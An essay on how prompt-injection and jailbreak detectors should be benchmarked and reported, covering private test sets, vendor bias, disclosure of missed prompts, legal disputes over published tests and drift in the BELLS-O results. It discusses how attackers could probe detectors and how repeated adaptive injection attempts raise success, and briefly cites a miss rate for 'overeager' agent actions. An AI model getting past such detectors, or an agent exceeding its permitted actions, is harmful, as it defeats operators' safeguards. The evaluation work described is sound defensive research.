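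Selection can favour one detector even if every label is correct. Suppose a company collects 1,000 attacks. Its own detector misses 100 of them, and a rival's detector misses a different 100. The company reviews its own detector's misses and removes 50 that it decides are too unclear to keep. Its detector now catches 900 of 950 attacks, or 94.7 percent, and the rival's catches 850, or 89.5 percent. The company has gained a five-point lead by removing 5 percent of the texts, perhaps with a good reason for each one. This could happen without any intention to cheat, because a company would naturally start looking for faulty texts among its own detector's errors.

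In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a post on the blog of the ICLR machine-learning conference, Bansal and Maini (2025) tested for a similar bias. They used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stand in for the annotators of two companies that both sell training data and rank models. Each annotator answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one model on each set of answers. The annotators then judged both models' replies to 805 other queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7 percent of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39.1 percent of the time. Neither model had seen the test queries in training, so the bias came from the annotators' preferences.

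A detector benchmark compares verdicts with fixed labels, which leaves less room for subjective judgment. But if the same people label a vendor's training data and its test set, they will probably resolve borderline cases the way the vendor's detector has learned to. Bansal and Maini suggest that private evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties, which would help where a ranking company has undisclosed clients. Lakera obviously has an interest because it sells one of the ranked products, so it would gain more credibility from letting someone else check the data than from a disclosure.

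Open data also lets researchers look for the cause of an error. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a public benchmark for injection detectors, records the source of each benign text. One detector had an F1 above 98 percent on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the benign, security-related texts from public collections. Training with extra hard negatives removed nearly all false alarms on the benchmark's curated texts, but many remained on the texts from public collections. A single score on a private set would hide this difference. Shire and Kim also object that the published figures for two open detectors come from the developers' private test sets, so nobody else can verify them.

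### Between open and secret

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, which consists of what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. PINT follows this plan only in part, because a list of five categories doesn't show that a high score predicts good protection.

They count the scoring rule as content and would hide it too. This seems unnecessary for detectors. A vendor that knows the score is the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1 percent still has to catch more attacks in texts it hasn't seen to raise its score, and readers need the rule to interpret the result.

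There are several ways to keep prompts private while giving outsiders some means of checking them.

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Automatic collection of the prompts as training data, and easy access to harmful texts | An approved user may train on the prompts or pass them on |
| Public development set and private test set | Tuning a detector to the final test | Wrong labels in the private part |
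| Neutral host that runs submitted detectors | Exposure of the prompts to vendors, and a keeper with a product to sell | Some vendors won't submit their software |
| Hash published in advance | Changes to the test set after the results are known | Biased selection before the hash |
| Release of retired prompts | Errors that stay hidden forever | Errors come to light late, and vendors learn the test's style |

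#### Gated access

Waibl and colleagues released all four BELLS-O datasets under gated access. The most sensitive one contains model answers with harmful instructions, which they think should not circulate publicly. Restricting access therefore protects against misuse as well as contamination. Applicants for the *BELLS Jailbreak Dataset* must identify themselves and explain in full sentences why they need this exact dataset. CeSIA rejects those who could use another dataset instead.

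This lets a serious critic check the labels, but it also takes the prompts out of CeSIA's control. CeSIA's *BELLS-O Datasets* page on Hugging Face has listed 184 downloads of the jailbreak set and 26 of the model answers. Some of these may have been CeSIA's own, but any other copy could end up in someone's training data.

#### A public part and a private part

Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, gives participants public feedback while they develop their programs and then ranks them on a hidden test set. A detector benchmark could likewise publish 500 labelled prompts and keep 2,500 private. Vendors could then see the labelling rule and object to it before the test.

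Organisers who publish some prompts and keep the rest private have to decide how to divide them. If they split one collection at random, a large gap between a detector's public and private scores suggests that its developers overfitted to the public prompts. But the developers can also learn patterns from the public prompts that recur in the private ones, which improves their scores on the private part. Taking the private prompts from other sources avoids this, but a gap may then only mean that those prompts are harder.

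#### A neutral host

The best-established example is NIST's testing of face-recognition algorithms. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them all on private images under the same conditions and publishes detailed reports. NIST often keeps the images secret even after a test has ended. Outsiders can't check the data, but they have less reason to distrust NIST because it sells no face-recognition software and so has no product to favour.

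A host could do the same with any detector that runs on its own machines, including the small open classifiers and some commercial products. Lakera's *Container version* (2026), a release note from February, mentions improvements for customers who run the detector themselves. The host could run such a version offline, so that no prompt could reach the vendor. The result would apply only to that version, and the vendor's hosted service might behave differently.

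#### A hash published in advance

A benchmark's maintainer can publish a hash of the complete test file before testing any detector. Anyone who later receives the file, whether an auditor or the public, can recompute the hash and see whether the file has changed. In the example with 1,000 attacks, once the company had published the hash, it could no longer secretly remove the attacks its detector missed, though it could still have removed them beforehand.

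Shire and Kim publish hashes together with the data, which lets users confirm that they have the same files as everyone else. Committing to a secret set is a different use of hashes, and it requires publishing the hash before the data.

The keeper could also publish a separate hash for each prompt, and later prove that a retired prompt had been in the test without revealing the others. With a set like PINT, however, anyone could hash every prompt in the public datasets and use any matches to identify part of the test. The keeper can prevent this by adding a long random string to each prompt before hashing it, then releasing the string together with the prompt.

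#### Retired prompts

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, has released some of its past conversations and votes, which researchers can study. But Bansal and Maini point out that developers have since trained models on these conversations to improve their Arena ratings. Training on the old questions helps because new visitors ask similar ones.

A detector benchmark would have the same problem if each new round came from the same generator and attack techniques, so its maintainer would have to change those as well as the wording. Publishing the retired round would let outsiders count its wrong labels and judge how far to trust the next one.

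### Hosted detectors and the prompts they receive

Testing a hosted detector requires sending it the prompts, so the vendor gets a copy even if they aren't public. Waibl and colleagues sent Lakera Guard all four of their datasets, about 18,000 items in total. They didn't send the labels, but a security company could label most of the prompts itself. Lakera would face the same problem if a rival's hosted service were tested on PINT, because the rival would then see Lakera's secret prompts.

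*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, estimates that the two companies with the most access had each received about a fifth of the site's test data. It also found that one company had tested 27 private variants of a model before releasing one. Keeping the test set secret doesn't stop companies from picking the variant that scores best, unless the organisers limit the number of attempts or publish all the results.

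Nothing indicates that Lakera trained on BELLS-O's prompts. Training on the first run's prompts could explain why Lakera caught more harmful answers in the second run, but so could an ordinary update. Its false-positive rate on harmless requests also rose, whereas training on correctly labelled copies of those requests should have lowered it.

#### Logging terms

A tester can ask the vendor to agree in writing not to train on the test prompts, and either not to store them or to delete them by a certain date. The agreement should also cover error reports. Lakera writes in the February release note that it updated its injection models using customer feedback. This doesn't mean that it trains on logged prompts, but a tester who reports a specific missed attack gives the vendor both the prompt and its label. It is safer to report such errors only after retiring the prompts.

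The tester can't inspect the vendor's servers, so these terms depend on trust, but an experiment can provide some evidence of whether the vendor followed them. Suppose the tester randomly divides 1,000 attacks into two halves, keeping near-duplicates together, and sends the first half in January and both halves in July. If the detector catches 97 percent of the first half and 91 percent of the second in July, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the earlier exposure probably helped. If it catches about the same share of each, any improvement since January came from something else. The experiment works only once for each set of prompts, because by the end the vendor has seen them all.

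#### Rotation

Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden prompts regularly and limiting how often a system sees the same ones. They cite SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from the data company Scale AI. SEAL excludes models that may have seen the prompts through earlier requests. A strict version of this rule would allow each hosted detector only one test per set of prompts. Hosted detectors can change at any time, so that result may soon be out of date, and each retest would require new prompts.

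Few organisations could produce fresh prompts every night. Nightly regression tests are meant to find changes in the detector, so they can use public or already exposed prompts. The fresh prompts can be kept for a comparison held perhaps twice a year, in which every vendor's detector receives them within the same few days.

New prompts also make scores from different rounds hard to compare. If a detector's score falls from 92 to 87 percent, the detector may have become worse or the new attacks may be harder. The tester can tell these apart by running an unchanged detector, such as a saved copy of an open classifier, in both rounds. If that detector also loses about five points, the new prompts are probably harder. A single detector could be unusually weak against the new attacks, so using several with different designs would give a better estimate.

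## Should results for named products be published?

A tester who keeps the prompts private still has to decide whether to send each vendor its own scores, publish all the scores under labels such as "Product A", or publish them with the products' names. Researchers can learn from anonymous results how detectors tend to fail, but the mail assistant's company can't use them to choose a product.

### What buyers and sellers gain

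Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails* (2026), an online directory, lists 17 products that block prompt injections and jailbreaks, 12 of them commercial or cloud services. To compare them all, a company would need a dozen accounts, code for 17 interfaces, a labelled test set and somebody who knows how to choose a threshold. Running the checks costs little, but if the work takes three weeks and a hundred companies do it separately, they spend 300 weeks on work that one published comparison could mostly replace. Each company would then only have to test a shortlist on its own mail.

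Without published comparisons, buyers depend on what sellers tell them. The test laboratory SecureIQLab argues in its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) that feature checklists, marketing claims and limited trial deployments can't reliably show how well a product handles AI risks. SecureIQLab sells testing, so it benefits if buyers agree, but measurements of individual detectors support its argument. For example, Jacob and colleagues measured a detection rate for the first Prompt Guard that was less than a fifth of the rate Meta had reported.

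Sellers publicize favorable independent results. In 2017, the test laboratory NSS Labs ranked 13 endpoint security products, which protect individual computers. Cylance's product came third, and the company issued a press release about it, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. CrowdStrike's product came twelfth, and the company had gone to court to stop the report. If vendors decided which results became public, buyers would mostly see good ones.

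Publication may also lead vendors to improve their products. In 2024, Li and Liu reported very high false-positive rates for the first Prompt Guard, and Meta later replaced it with a version that does much better on Meta's own test. However, Meta could have found the same faults without outside criticism. When NSS Labs (2019) ended a lawsuit against several vendors, it credited "sunshine" with making them more willing to work with testers. This is NSS Labs' own account, and it concerns the vendors' conduct, so it is weak evidence that their products improved. The evidence that publication improves products is weak compared with the evidence that sellers' figures are misleading.

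### What attackers learn

A published result could show attackers which attacks a product misses. How much this helps them depends on how detailed the result is and on what they could find out themselves. Anyone can download Prompt Guard 2 or PIGuard and test it in private, and Waibl and colleagues tested Lakera Guard on its free tier.

| Published detail | Use to a buyer | Use to an attacker who can query the product |
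|---|---|---|
| Total detection rate and FPR | Drawing up a shortlist | Almost none |
| Rates by attack type | Matching a product to the attacks expected | Saves perhaps a hundred queries |
| Individual missed prompts | Checking labels and repeating the test | Small if the prompts are already public, larger if they are new |
| Working attacks | Seeing what damage a miss can do | Saves nearly all the work |

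An attacker who sees a total detection rate of 92 percent learns that 8 percent of the attacks in the test collection got through, but not which ones. In theory, the attacker could also use a ranking to pick a company with the weakest detector, but would have to learn elsewhere which companies use that product.

Rates by attack type are more specific, but an attacker can roughly estimate them with a few prompts. Suppose a detector catches 98 percent of one type and 30 percent of another. An attacker who sends ten prompts of each type will probably see about ten flags for the first and three for the second, which is enough to notice the difference. Testing all 13 techniques in BELLS-O's jailbreak set this way takes 130 checks, which would cost less than two cents at the price Waibl and colleagues paid to run Qwen3Guard. The published table therefore saves the attacker very little, while the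 mail assistant's company learns from it whether the product can handle injections in incoming mail.

This comparison changes if attackers can't get the product. Some vendors sell only to companies they have checked, or tune the detector for each customer. Someone who emails the mail assistant usually doesn't see the detector's verdict either. A detailed table of results for such a product would give attackers information that is otherwise hard to get. The tester could instead report results for broad groups, such as all obfuscation techniques together, which would still let buyers compare products.

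An individual missed prompt is more useful to an attacker, although the model behind the detector may still refuse or ignore it. If the prompt comes from a public collection, an attacker with access to the detector can find it by running the whole collection. Checking a set as large as BELLS-O's 6,406 jailbreak prompts would cost about 83 cents at the same price. If the prompt is new, publishing it gives attackers something they didn't have, and the prompt can no longer serve as a private test item.

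A working attack is a prompt that the detector misses and that makes the application do something harmful, such as forwarding invoices. Publishing one lets people without any skill copy it. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and test laboratories, addresses this risk in its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). The draft covers products that protect AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions. If results could reveal new attack methods or ways around a product, AMTSO wants testers either to follow responsible disclosure, by telling the vendor and allowing time for a repair before publication, or to redact the results.

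The value of an early warning depends on who can repair the product. The vendor of a hosted detector can update it for every customer at once. The developer of a downloadable detector can release a new version, but old copies stay in use until their operators replace them. If a detector has been abandoned, there may be nobody to act on the warning. According to Agent Security Index, the developers of LLM Guard archived it in July 2026 and no longer maintain it. A tester could help its users decide to switch by telling them its error rates, without publishing any prompt that gets past it.

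Total scores and rates by broad attack type are usually safe to publish. Missed prompts from a private set can go to the vendor and approved reviewers. A working attack should stay private until the vendor has had a fixed period to repair the fault. Without a deadline, a vendor could prevent publication by never finishing the repair.

### False assurance and tuning

A good score can also do harm by making a buyer careless. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) argues that buyers read "catches 95 percent" as a guarantee, though the figure describes a fixed test set and real attackers can try again. The post also quotes Willison's remark that 95 percent is "very much a failing grade" in web security. It appeared on the blog of Zuplo, which sells software that controls what AI agents can access.

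If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 99.4 percent chance in 100. In practice the attempts are not independent, because a detector that catches one wording will usually catch close copies. Blind repetition is therefore less effective than this calculation suggests, though attackers who learn from each failure can do better.

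Repeated attempts can make a successful injection much more likely. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, relayed by nate, about 0.1 percent of single injection attempts succeeded, while attackers given 100 adaptive attempts succeeded 5 to 6 percent of the time, roughly fifty times as often. If each attempt were independent and had exactly a 0.1 percent chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 9.5 percent of the time. Rounding in the 0.1 percent figure could account for much of the gap between that result and the reported rate. These figures are for a model with its developer's defences, so the increase for a separate detector could be larger or smaller.

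The post recommends buying a detector as one layer and relying on fixed limits, such as which tools an agent may use and where it may send data. Zuplo sells such limits, but the advice is sound for a mail assistant. If the assistant can send mail only to addresses the employee has approved, an injection that the detector misses can't make it forward the invoices to a stranger. None of this is a reason to withhold test results, because a buyer who doesn't see an independent score will still see the vendor's 95 percent, probably without a warning about repeated attempts.

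Rankings also give vendors a reason to tune their detectors to the test. Keeping the prompts private and replacing them regularly makes this harder. Some tuning helps customers, for example when work on a benchmark's hard negatives also reduces false alarms on ordinary mail. The risk from tuning is greatest when buyers look only at the total score, because vendors can then work on whichever part of the test is easiest to improve.

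### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

A wrongly configured test can damage a vendor whose product works. The best-documented dispute about this comes from endpoint security. In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test its Falcon product privately. The companies fell out over the quality of the tests, which counted legitimate software such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs then obtained Falcon through a reseller and included it in a public test.

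CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs planned to present the results at a large security conference. It asked the court to stop the publication. The judge refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017), for several reasons:

- **The private contract.** It barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information for a public test. The judge was not convinced that NSS Labs had done so.
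- **CrowdStrike's standard terms.** They prohibited "any competitive analysis" of the product, and the company that supplied Falcon to NSS Labs had accepted them. The judge found no evidence that NSS Labs knew of that contract. Any breach had also already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.
- **Trade secrets.** NSS Labs tested how Falcon responded to threats and planned to publish only that. The report didn't reveal how Falcon detects them.
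- **Harm.** CrowdStrike could answer a wrong result in public. A delay would hurt NSS Labs more, because readers lose interest in tests of old products.

The judge added that the public has "a very real interest" in information about products on the market. As a sign of this interest, the judge cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop a party from assessing a product's performance.

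The ruling was preliminary, rested on limited evidence, and settled only whether NSS Labs could publish that week. The judge didn't decide whether a ban on competitive analysis is valid or whether the Act would void CrowdStrike's terms. Detector vendors and large customers often negotiate contracts individually, and a law about standard-form contracts may not cover those.

The ruling also didn't establish that the test was right. The judge described the data as "likely true and legitimately obtained", but CrowdStrike objected that Falcon's prevention features had been off. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike responds to NSS Labs lawsuit over product testing*, NSS Labs replied that it couldn't finish some tests because CrowdStrike had remotely disabled the product partway through. In May 2019, the companies reached a confidential settlement and NSS Labs retracted the result. In a statement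 quoted by Dark Reading, NSS Labs said that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled".

By then the rating had been public for more than two years. CrowdStrike had responded immediately, as the judge expected, but readers had no way to choose between two incompatible explanations. The retraction doesn't fully resolve this either, because NSS Labs made it as part of a settlement with secret terms. A new test by another laboratory would have been better evidence.

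A similar dispute could easily arise over a detector. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard's rank depended on how the testers counted one of its labels, and Lakera could object that the testers used its default policy. Testers can avoid much of this disagreement by asking each vendor to confirm the settings before the run, and by reporting results for the default and recommended settings separately. For products that protect agents, AMTSO wants testers to document the version, configuration and policy settings, and to keep detailed logs, including the product's own. Such logs could have shown when Falcon's prevention features were off.

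### Clauses that forbid benchmarks

CrowdStrike's ban on competitive analysis resembles a DeWitt clause, a contract term that forbids customers from publishing test results for a named product without the supplier's approval. Wheeler (2017), in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal*, describes such clauses as common in commercial software licences and blames them for the lack of serious published comparisons.

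The name comes from David DeWitt, a database researcher. With Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, he tested several databases and published the results, which showed that Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, called his department chair and demanded that the university fire him. The university did not fire him. DeWitt recalled that, except for IBM, "everybody soon inserted this clause".

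Vendors defend these clauses as protection against bad tests. They argue that requiring approval lets them make sure reviewers have the latest version and documentation. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003), an article by three lawyers, adds that vendors fear misleading figures from competitors. The Falcon test shows that faulty results are a real risk. But a vendor with a right of approval can block a correct result as easily as a faulty one, and it has more reason to block the correct one if its product does badly.

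#### The Network Associates case

In July 1999, the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, including one from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. Network Associates had refused permission for the review. After its product was reviewed poorly, it protested and quoted a notice printed on its software disks. Under "other rules and regulations", the notice barred customers from disclosing benchmark results or publishing reviews without the company's consent.

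The Attorney General of New York sued the company. In *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc.* (2003), Judge Marilyn Shafer held that the notice could deceive customers. The licence in the box contained no such ban and described itself as the entire agreement, so a customer who read both might conclude that the ban came from a law or some outside authority. The Attorney General had to show only that the wording could mislead people, not that it had misled anyone.

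Shafer prohibited the notice and ordered the company to tell the Attorney General 30 days before it used any new wording that restricts the publication of tests. The Attorney General had asked for a penalty of 50 cents per copy, but she postponed setting the penalty because nobody yet knew how many copies carried the notice.

The ruling leaves open whether a vendor can enforce a clearly worded ban in the licence itself. FindLaw reads it narrowly, as a judgment about deceptive wording. *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, counts it as a finding that the clause is unenforceable, but notes that the judge gave no reasons. The opinion supports the narrower reading, since the judge mentions unenforceability only in passing and discusses the deception at length. A tester who has accepted a clear ban shouldn't rely on this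 case.

By then, Network Associates had replaced the ban in at least some products with a request that testers check with the company that they had the current version. The request addresses the concern about outdated versions without giving the vendor a veto. However, the company was inconsistent, as a licence printed in September 2001 still restricted the publication of benchmarks.

A 2002 amendment to a model state law on software contracts would protect public discussion of software, but only for "end-user" customers and products that are generally available in their final form. Only Maryland and Virginia had adopted the model law by 2003. Critics quoted by FindLaw doubted that a magazine reviewer counts as an end user. A hosted detector that changes every week and has settings tuned for each customer would raise similar doubts about what its final form is.

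### Contract terms at cloud providers

Several cloud providers that now sell detectors, or whose customers sell them, have had contract terms about benchmarks. The known examples differ considerably, and most come from disputes about databases.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used a reciprocal clause on benchmarks. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes the January 2020 wording, in which the customer agrees that AWS may test the customer's products and disclose the results "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in the customer's own terms. AWS now sells a detector as part of Bedrock Guardrails. If such a clause applies to it, a rival vendor that publishes a comparison with Bedrock Guardrails might have to accept a published test of the vendor's product, even if the vendor's contracts forbid one. This would not affect a university with no product to sell.

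Google Cloud's terms for its Spanner database appear to be stricter. According to the forum post *DeWitt Clause*, customers need Google's written consent before they publish benchmark results. This is one person's reading of a term about a database, and it doesn't show what applies to Model Armor, Google's detector. Databricks, a data company, removed its DeWitt clause and urged the rest of the industry to do the same. Its announcement, quoted by Curated SQL, also mentions that Databricks had just set an official speed record, so it had good results to show.

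Cloud providers can change their terms at any time, so a tester should save a dated copy of the terms for each detector and get written permission if the terms require it. Open-source licences allow anyone to run the software for any purpose, so these restrictions mainly affect commercial products, which can distort a ranking. According to FindLaw, some publications had to leave products out of their comparisons because the manufacturer refused to supply a copy and then cited its benchmark clause. A detector ranking should therefore name any products left out for contractual reasons, because readers may otherwise assume that the top-ranked product is the best on the market.

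### Advance notice and the anti-malware standard

AMTSO responded to disputes over test methods with a voluntary standard for how testers and vendors should deal with each other, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (version 1.2, 2019). According to TechTarget, a laboratory that wants to comply must notify AMTSO and publish a detailed test plan before it starts. Vendors can then point out problems with the design.

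NSS Labs believed the standard was being used against testers. In September 2018 it sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. It alleged that the vendors allowed only laboratories that followed the standard to test their products, and that this amounted to a boycott of the others. CrowdStrike called the suit groundless and described NSS Labs as a "pay-to-play" business.

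AMTSO asked for an exemption that US law gives to bodies that set standards. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. The exemption requires a balance of interests, and AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumber testers among its members. The department took no position on whether a boycott had occurred.

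The court dismissed the claims in August 2019 without deciding on the exemption. According to *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*, by Schwabe, the law firm that represented AMTSO, the judge reasoned that the standard is voluntary and that adopting it by a member vote is not evidence of a conspiracy. TechTarget also reports that NSS Labs had failed to show any damage to the market. The court allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint, but in December NSS Labs withdrew it and wrote that AMTSO had become more balanced. NSS Labs kept the right to sue again.

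No court therefore decided whether vendors had used the standard to avoid unfavourable tests. The same worry would be reasonable for detectors. If vendors agree to accept only laboratories whose plans they like, advance notice lets them block the other tests. The risk is smaller when the tester can obtain the product without the vendor's help, as with a downloadable classifier.

With advance notice, a vendor could also retrain its detector on the announced attack types or, if the detector is hosted, change it during the test. The tester can limit this by announcing the categories, settings and scoring rule but keeping the prompts private. Vendors can still object to a bad labelling rule or a wrong configuration, and those objections are worth hearing early.

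A second notice, after the test and before publication, lets the vendor find mistakes. The tester should store all verdicts first, so that an update to the detector can't replace the original result. Vendors will dispute only the errors that hurt them, so if a vendor shows that a harmless message has the wrong label, the tester should correct the label for every product and check similar messages. An improved version of the detector can get a separate, dated result.

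### Laboratories that test AI firewalls

Commercial laboratories have begun to apply these procedures to detectors, which they often call AI firewalls. SecureIQLab published a test plan in March 2026, based on version 1.3 of AMTSO's standard. The plan covers products that inspect text going into and out of a language model, but excludes separate firewalls for agents. It lets vendors review and dispute the findings before the final report is published. SecureIQLab says on its website that the work is non-commissioned and includes 32 test scenarios.

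These scenarios include direct, indirect and obfuscated injections, but also oversized prompts, floods of requests, leaks of payment-card data, unsafe database commands and invented citations. A product could do well overall and still miss many injections, so the mail assistant's company would need the results for each scenario.

The plan contains no scores for any product. Agent Security Index has a laboratory field for each of its 17 products, and all of these fields are marked "pending". Buyers still have to rely mostly on research groups for the error rates of named detectors. One such group is CeSIA, whose BELLS-O results cover 33 systems.

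IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that NSS Labs published a white paper on testing guardrails in March, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. All three sell detectors. NSS Labs argues that many companies' AI systems fail basic tests with hostile prompts, a conclusion that helps to sell such products. This doesn't make it wrong, but if the same partnership published a ranking, it would need to explain how the sponsors' products were chosen and configured.

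#### Credit for the model's own refusals

AMTSO's draft would make tests of agents harder to misinterpret by giving the security product no credit when the model refuses an unsafe instruction on its own. The tester records these refusals separately. To see what the model does alone, the tester first runs every attack with the product switched off. An attack that fails in this run doesn't count as a miss for the product.

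Suppose a tester sends the mail assistant 100 injected messages. Without a detector, the assistant ignores 60 and obeys 40. With the detector on, it obeys 10 of those 40 and none of the others. The assistant and detector together resist 90 percent of the attacks, but the detector prevents 30 of the 40 that would have succeeded, or 75 percent. A vendor that advertised the 90 percent would be taking credit for attacks the assistant ignores without the detector.

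This rule conflicts with BELLS-O, where a detector should flag a jailbreak whether or not it would have worked. AMTSO's rule suits an operator who wants to know how much damage a product prevents, and BELLS-O's suits one who wants to recognise and block hostile users. AMTSO's rule also makes the result specific to one model. If a newer model obeys only 5 of the 100 messages, the detector is scored on only those five. Stopping four gives a score of 80 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 28 to 99 percent.

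### Injection rates from model developers

A model developer that runs its own safeguards could publish the same comparison, giving the model's injection rates with and without them. A low rate with the safeguards on could be due to the safeguards or to the model itself. If 5 percent of attacks succeed with the safeguards and 50 percent without them, the safeguards stop nine tenths of the attacks that would otherwise work. If only 6 percent succeed without them, the safeguards stop just a sixth of those attacks, and the low rate is mostly due to the model.

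The Anthropic figures relayed by nate lack the second half of such a pair. The rates rise from 0.1 percent for one attempt to 5 to 6 percent after a hundred, but they don't separate the effect of the model's training from that of any additional filters. A third figure, that auto mode in the programming tool Claude Code lets through about 17 percent of "overeager" actions, is a miss rate for a different problem and can't serve as the missing comparison. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish such an unflattering number, which makes it more believable than a vendor's claim of near-perfect protection.

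Even a single rate from a developer can help the mail assistant's company decide whether it needs a separate detector. If 1,000 of a million incoming messages were injections and the model obeyed 0.1 percent of them, the rate in Anthropic's test, about one attack would succeed without a detector. A detector that catches 95 percent of attacks would probably stop that one, but at an FPR of 1 percent it would also raise 9,990 false alarms. If the model obeyed 10 percent of the injections, the same detector would prevent about 95 successful attacks with the same number of false alarms.

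## How should results be published and kept current?

A published table stays the same when the detector, its default threshold, the test data or the scoring code changes.

A new default threshold is especially easy to overlook. Goehausen and Sousa report Gate AI's results at two thresholds, with false positive rates of 1.0 and 4.2 percent. If the company made the looser threshold its default, customers would get about four times as many false alarms as the 1.0 percent rate implies, even with the same model.

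### What changed in six months

Waibl and colleagues repeated their content moderation test after about six months and could compare detection rates for 22 systems. The rates stayed within two points for 17 systems on requests and for 16 on answers. Eight systems accounted for the 11 larger changes.

| System | Change on requests | Change on answers | Reason for the larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
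| ThinkGuard | +9.0 | +9.5 | Testers changed the code that reads its replies |
| ShieldGemma 2B | −6.5 | −8.6 | Testers set its temperature to 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.9 | +4.0 | Testers changed the code that reads its replies |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.3 | +7.0 | Testers stopped counting written refusals as misses |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | +1.2 | −3.2 | Testers changed the code that reads its replies |
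| Lakera Guard | −1.2 | +7.8 | Probably a vendor update |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +0.2 | Unknown, on the provider's side |
| GPT-5-nano | −3.0 | 0.0 | Unknown, on the provider's side |

Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Eight of the 11 large changes came from the testers' own code and settings. Someone who compared the two sets of results without this explanation might conclude that ThinkGuard's developers had greatly improved it.

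GPT-5.2's drop is harder to explain. Waibl and colleagues had requested a specific dated version of the model. Chance is an unlikely cause, because five repeated runs put the model's average within about 0.6 points. They point out that a provider can change the software and hardware a model runs on without changing the model's name.

Most of these scores were still roughly right after six months, but that gives the mail assistant's company only limited reassurance, because Waibl and colleagues ran the jailbreak and injection tests only once.

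### The two versions of BELLS-O

The BELLS-O paper has changed too. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Waibl and colleagues report results for 28 systems and write that on content moderation the best dedicated detectors match the most capable general models, run five to ten times faster and cost about a tenth as much. In a later version, they cover 33 systems and write that cost depends more on how the detector is run. The conference page still shows the first abstract.

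A dedicated detector can cost more or less than a general model, although a reader of that abstract would expect it to save money. At the prices in the later version, Qwen3Guard, the dedicated detector with the highest detection rate, costs 18 cents for one pass through 1,400 requests. The general model gpt-oss-120b costs 9 cents, and GPT-5.2 costs 69 cents. Processing the requests in batches on a cheaper graphics card lowers Qwen3Guard's cost to 0.6 cents, 1/115 of GPT-5.2's.

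These prices also leave out idle time. The machine on which Waibl and colleagues timed Qwen3Guard costs $2.39 an hour, or about $57 a day if a company reserves it around the clock. Checking 1,000 messages a day with gpt-oss-120b would cost about 6 cents. A small company that trusted the first abstract could pay hundreds of times more than necessary.

The first version was also inconsistent about cost. In the results section, Waibl and colleagues wrote that the most capable general models cost four to five times as much as the dedicated detectors. They called this gap modest and recommended dedicated detectors for their speed, not their price. In the conclusion, they wrote that the general models cost ten to a hundred times as much.

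#### The same verdicts in different groups

In the first version of their paper, Waibl and colleagues averaged jailbreak and injection datasets together, which gave Lakera Guard a false positive rate of 54.9 percent. In the later version, they separated the two tasks and reported 81.9 percent for jailbreaks and 14.4 percent for injections. The average of the five datasets with benign prompts is still 54.9 percent, so apparently only the averaging changed, not Lakera Guard's verdicts.

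The grouping matters even more for PIGuard. Its FPR averages about 35 percent across all five datasets, which would rule it out for almost any product, but only 0.3 percent on the injection datasets. The first version concludes that no dedicated detector offers an acceptable balance on jailbreaks, which at that point included injections. The mail assistant's company mainly needs to catch injections, so it might have rejected PIGuard for false alarms on a different task. Waibl and colleagues did warn in their limitations section that the combined average hid a large gap between the two tasks.

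They also revised a claim about general models. In the first version, they compared three pairs of related models and wrote that the more capable model in each pair reliably raised fewer false alarms. The later version has six pairs, and in one of them the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, flagged 3.6 points more of the benign prompts than gpt-oss-20b. That difference shrinks to 0.4 points if written refusals count as flags.

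The revision corrects or clarifies all of this, but only for readers who find it. A dated note on the conference page, linking to the new version, would help other readers find it.

### The older BELLS leaderboard

CeSIA's *BELLS Leaderboard*, which presents the results of the 2025 study, has aged differently. Its general models include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3, most of them released in 2024. BELLS-O tests none of them. The leaderboard's text gives confidence intervals, but no test dates and no version numbers for the dedicated detectors. GPT-4 ranks first, and a visitor could easily mistake that for a current recommendation.

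Readers can't even tell from CeSIA's text which Claude model earned the scores. A note on the method lists Claude 3 Sonnet, but the commentary on the results discusses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a different model.

The paper swaps the detection rates for jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, so the leaderboard is more reliable on this point. When the same results appear in two places, someone has to check both after every correction.

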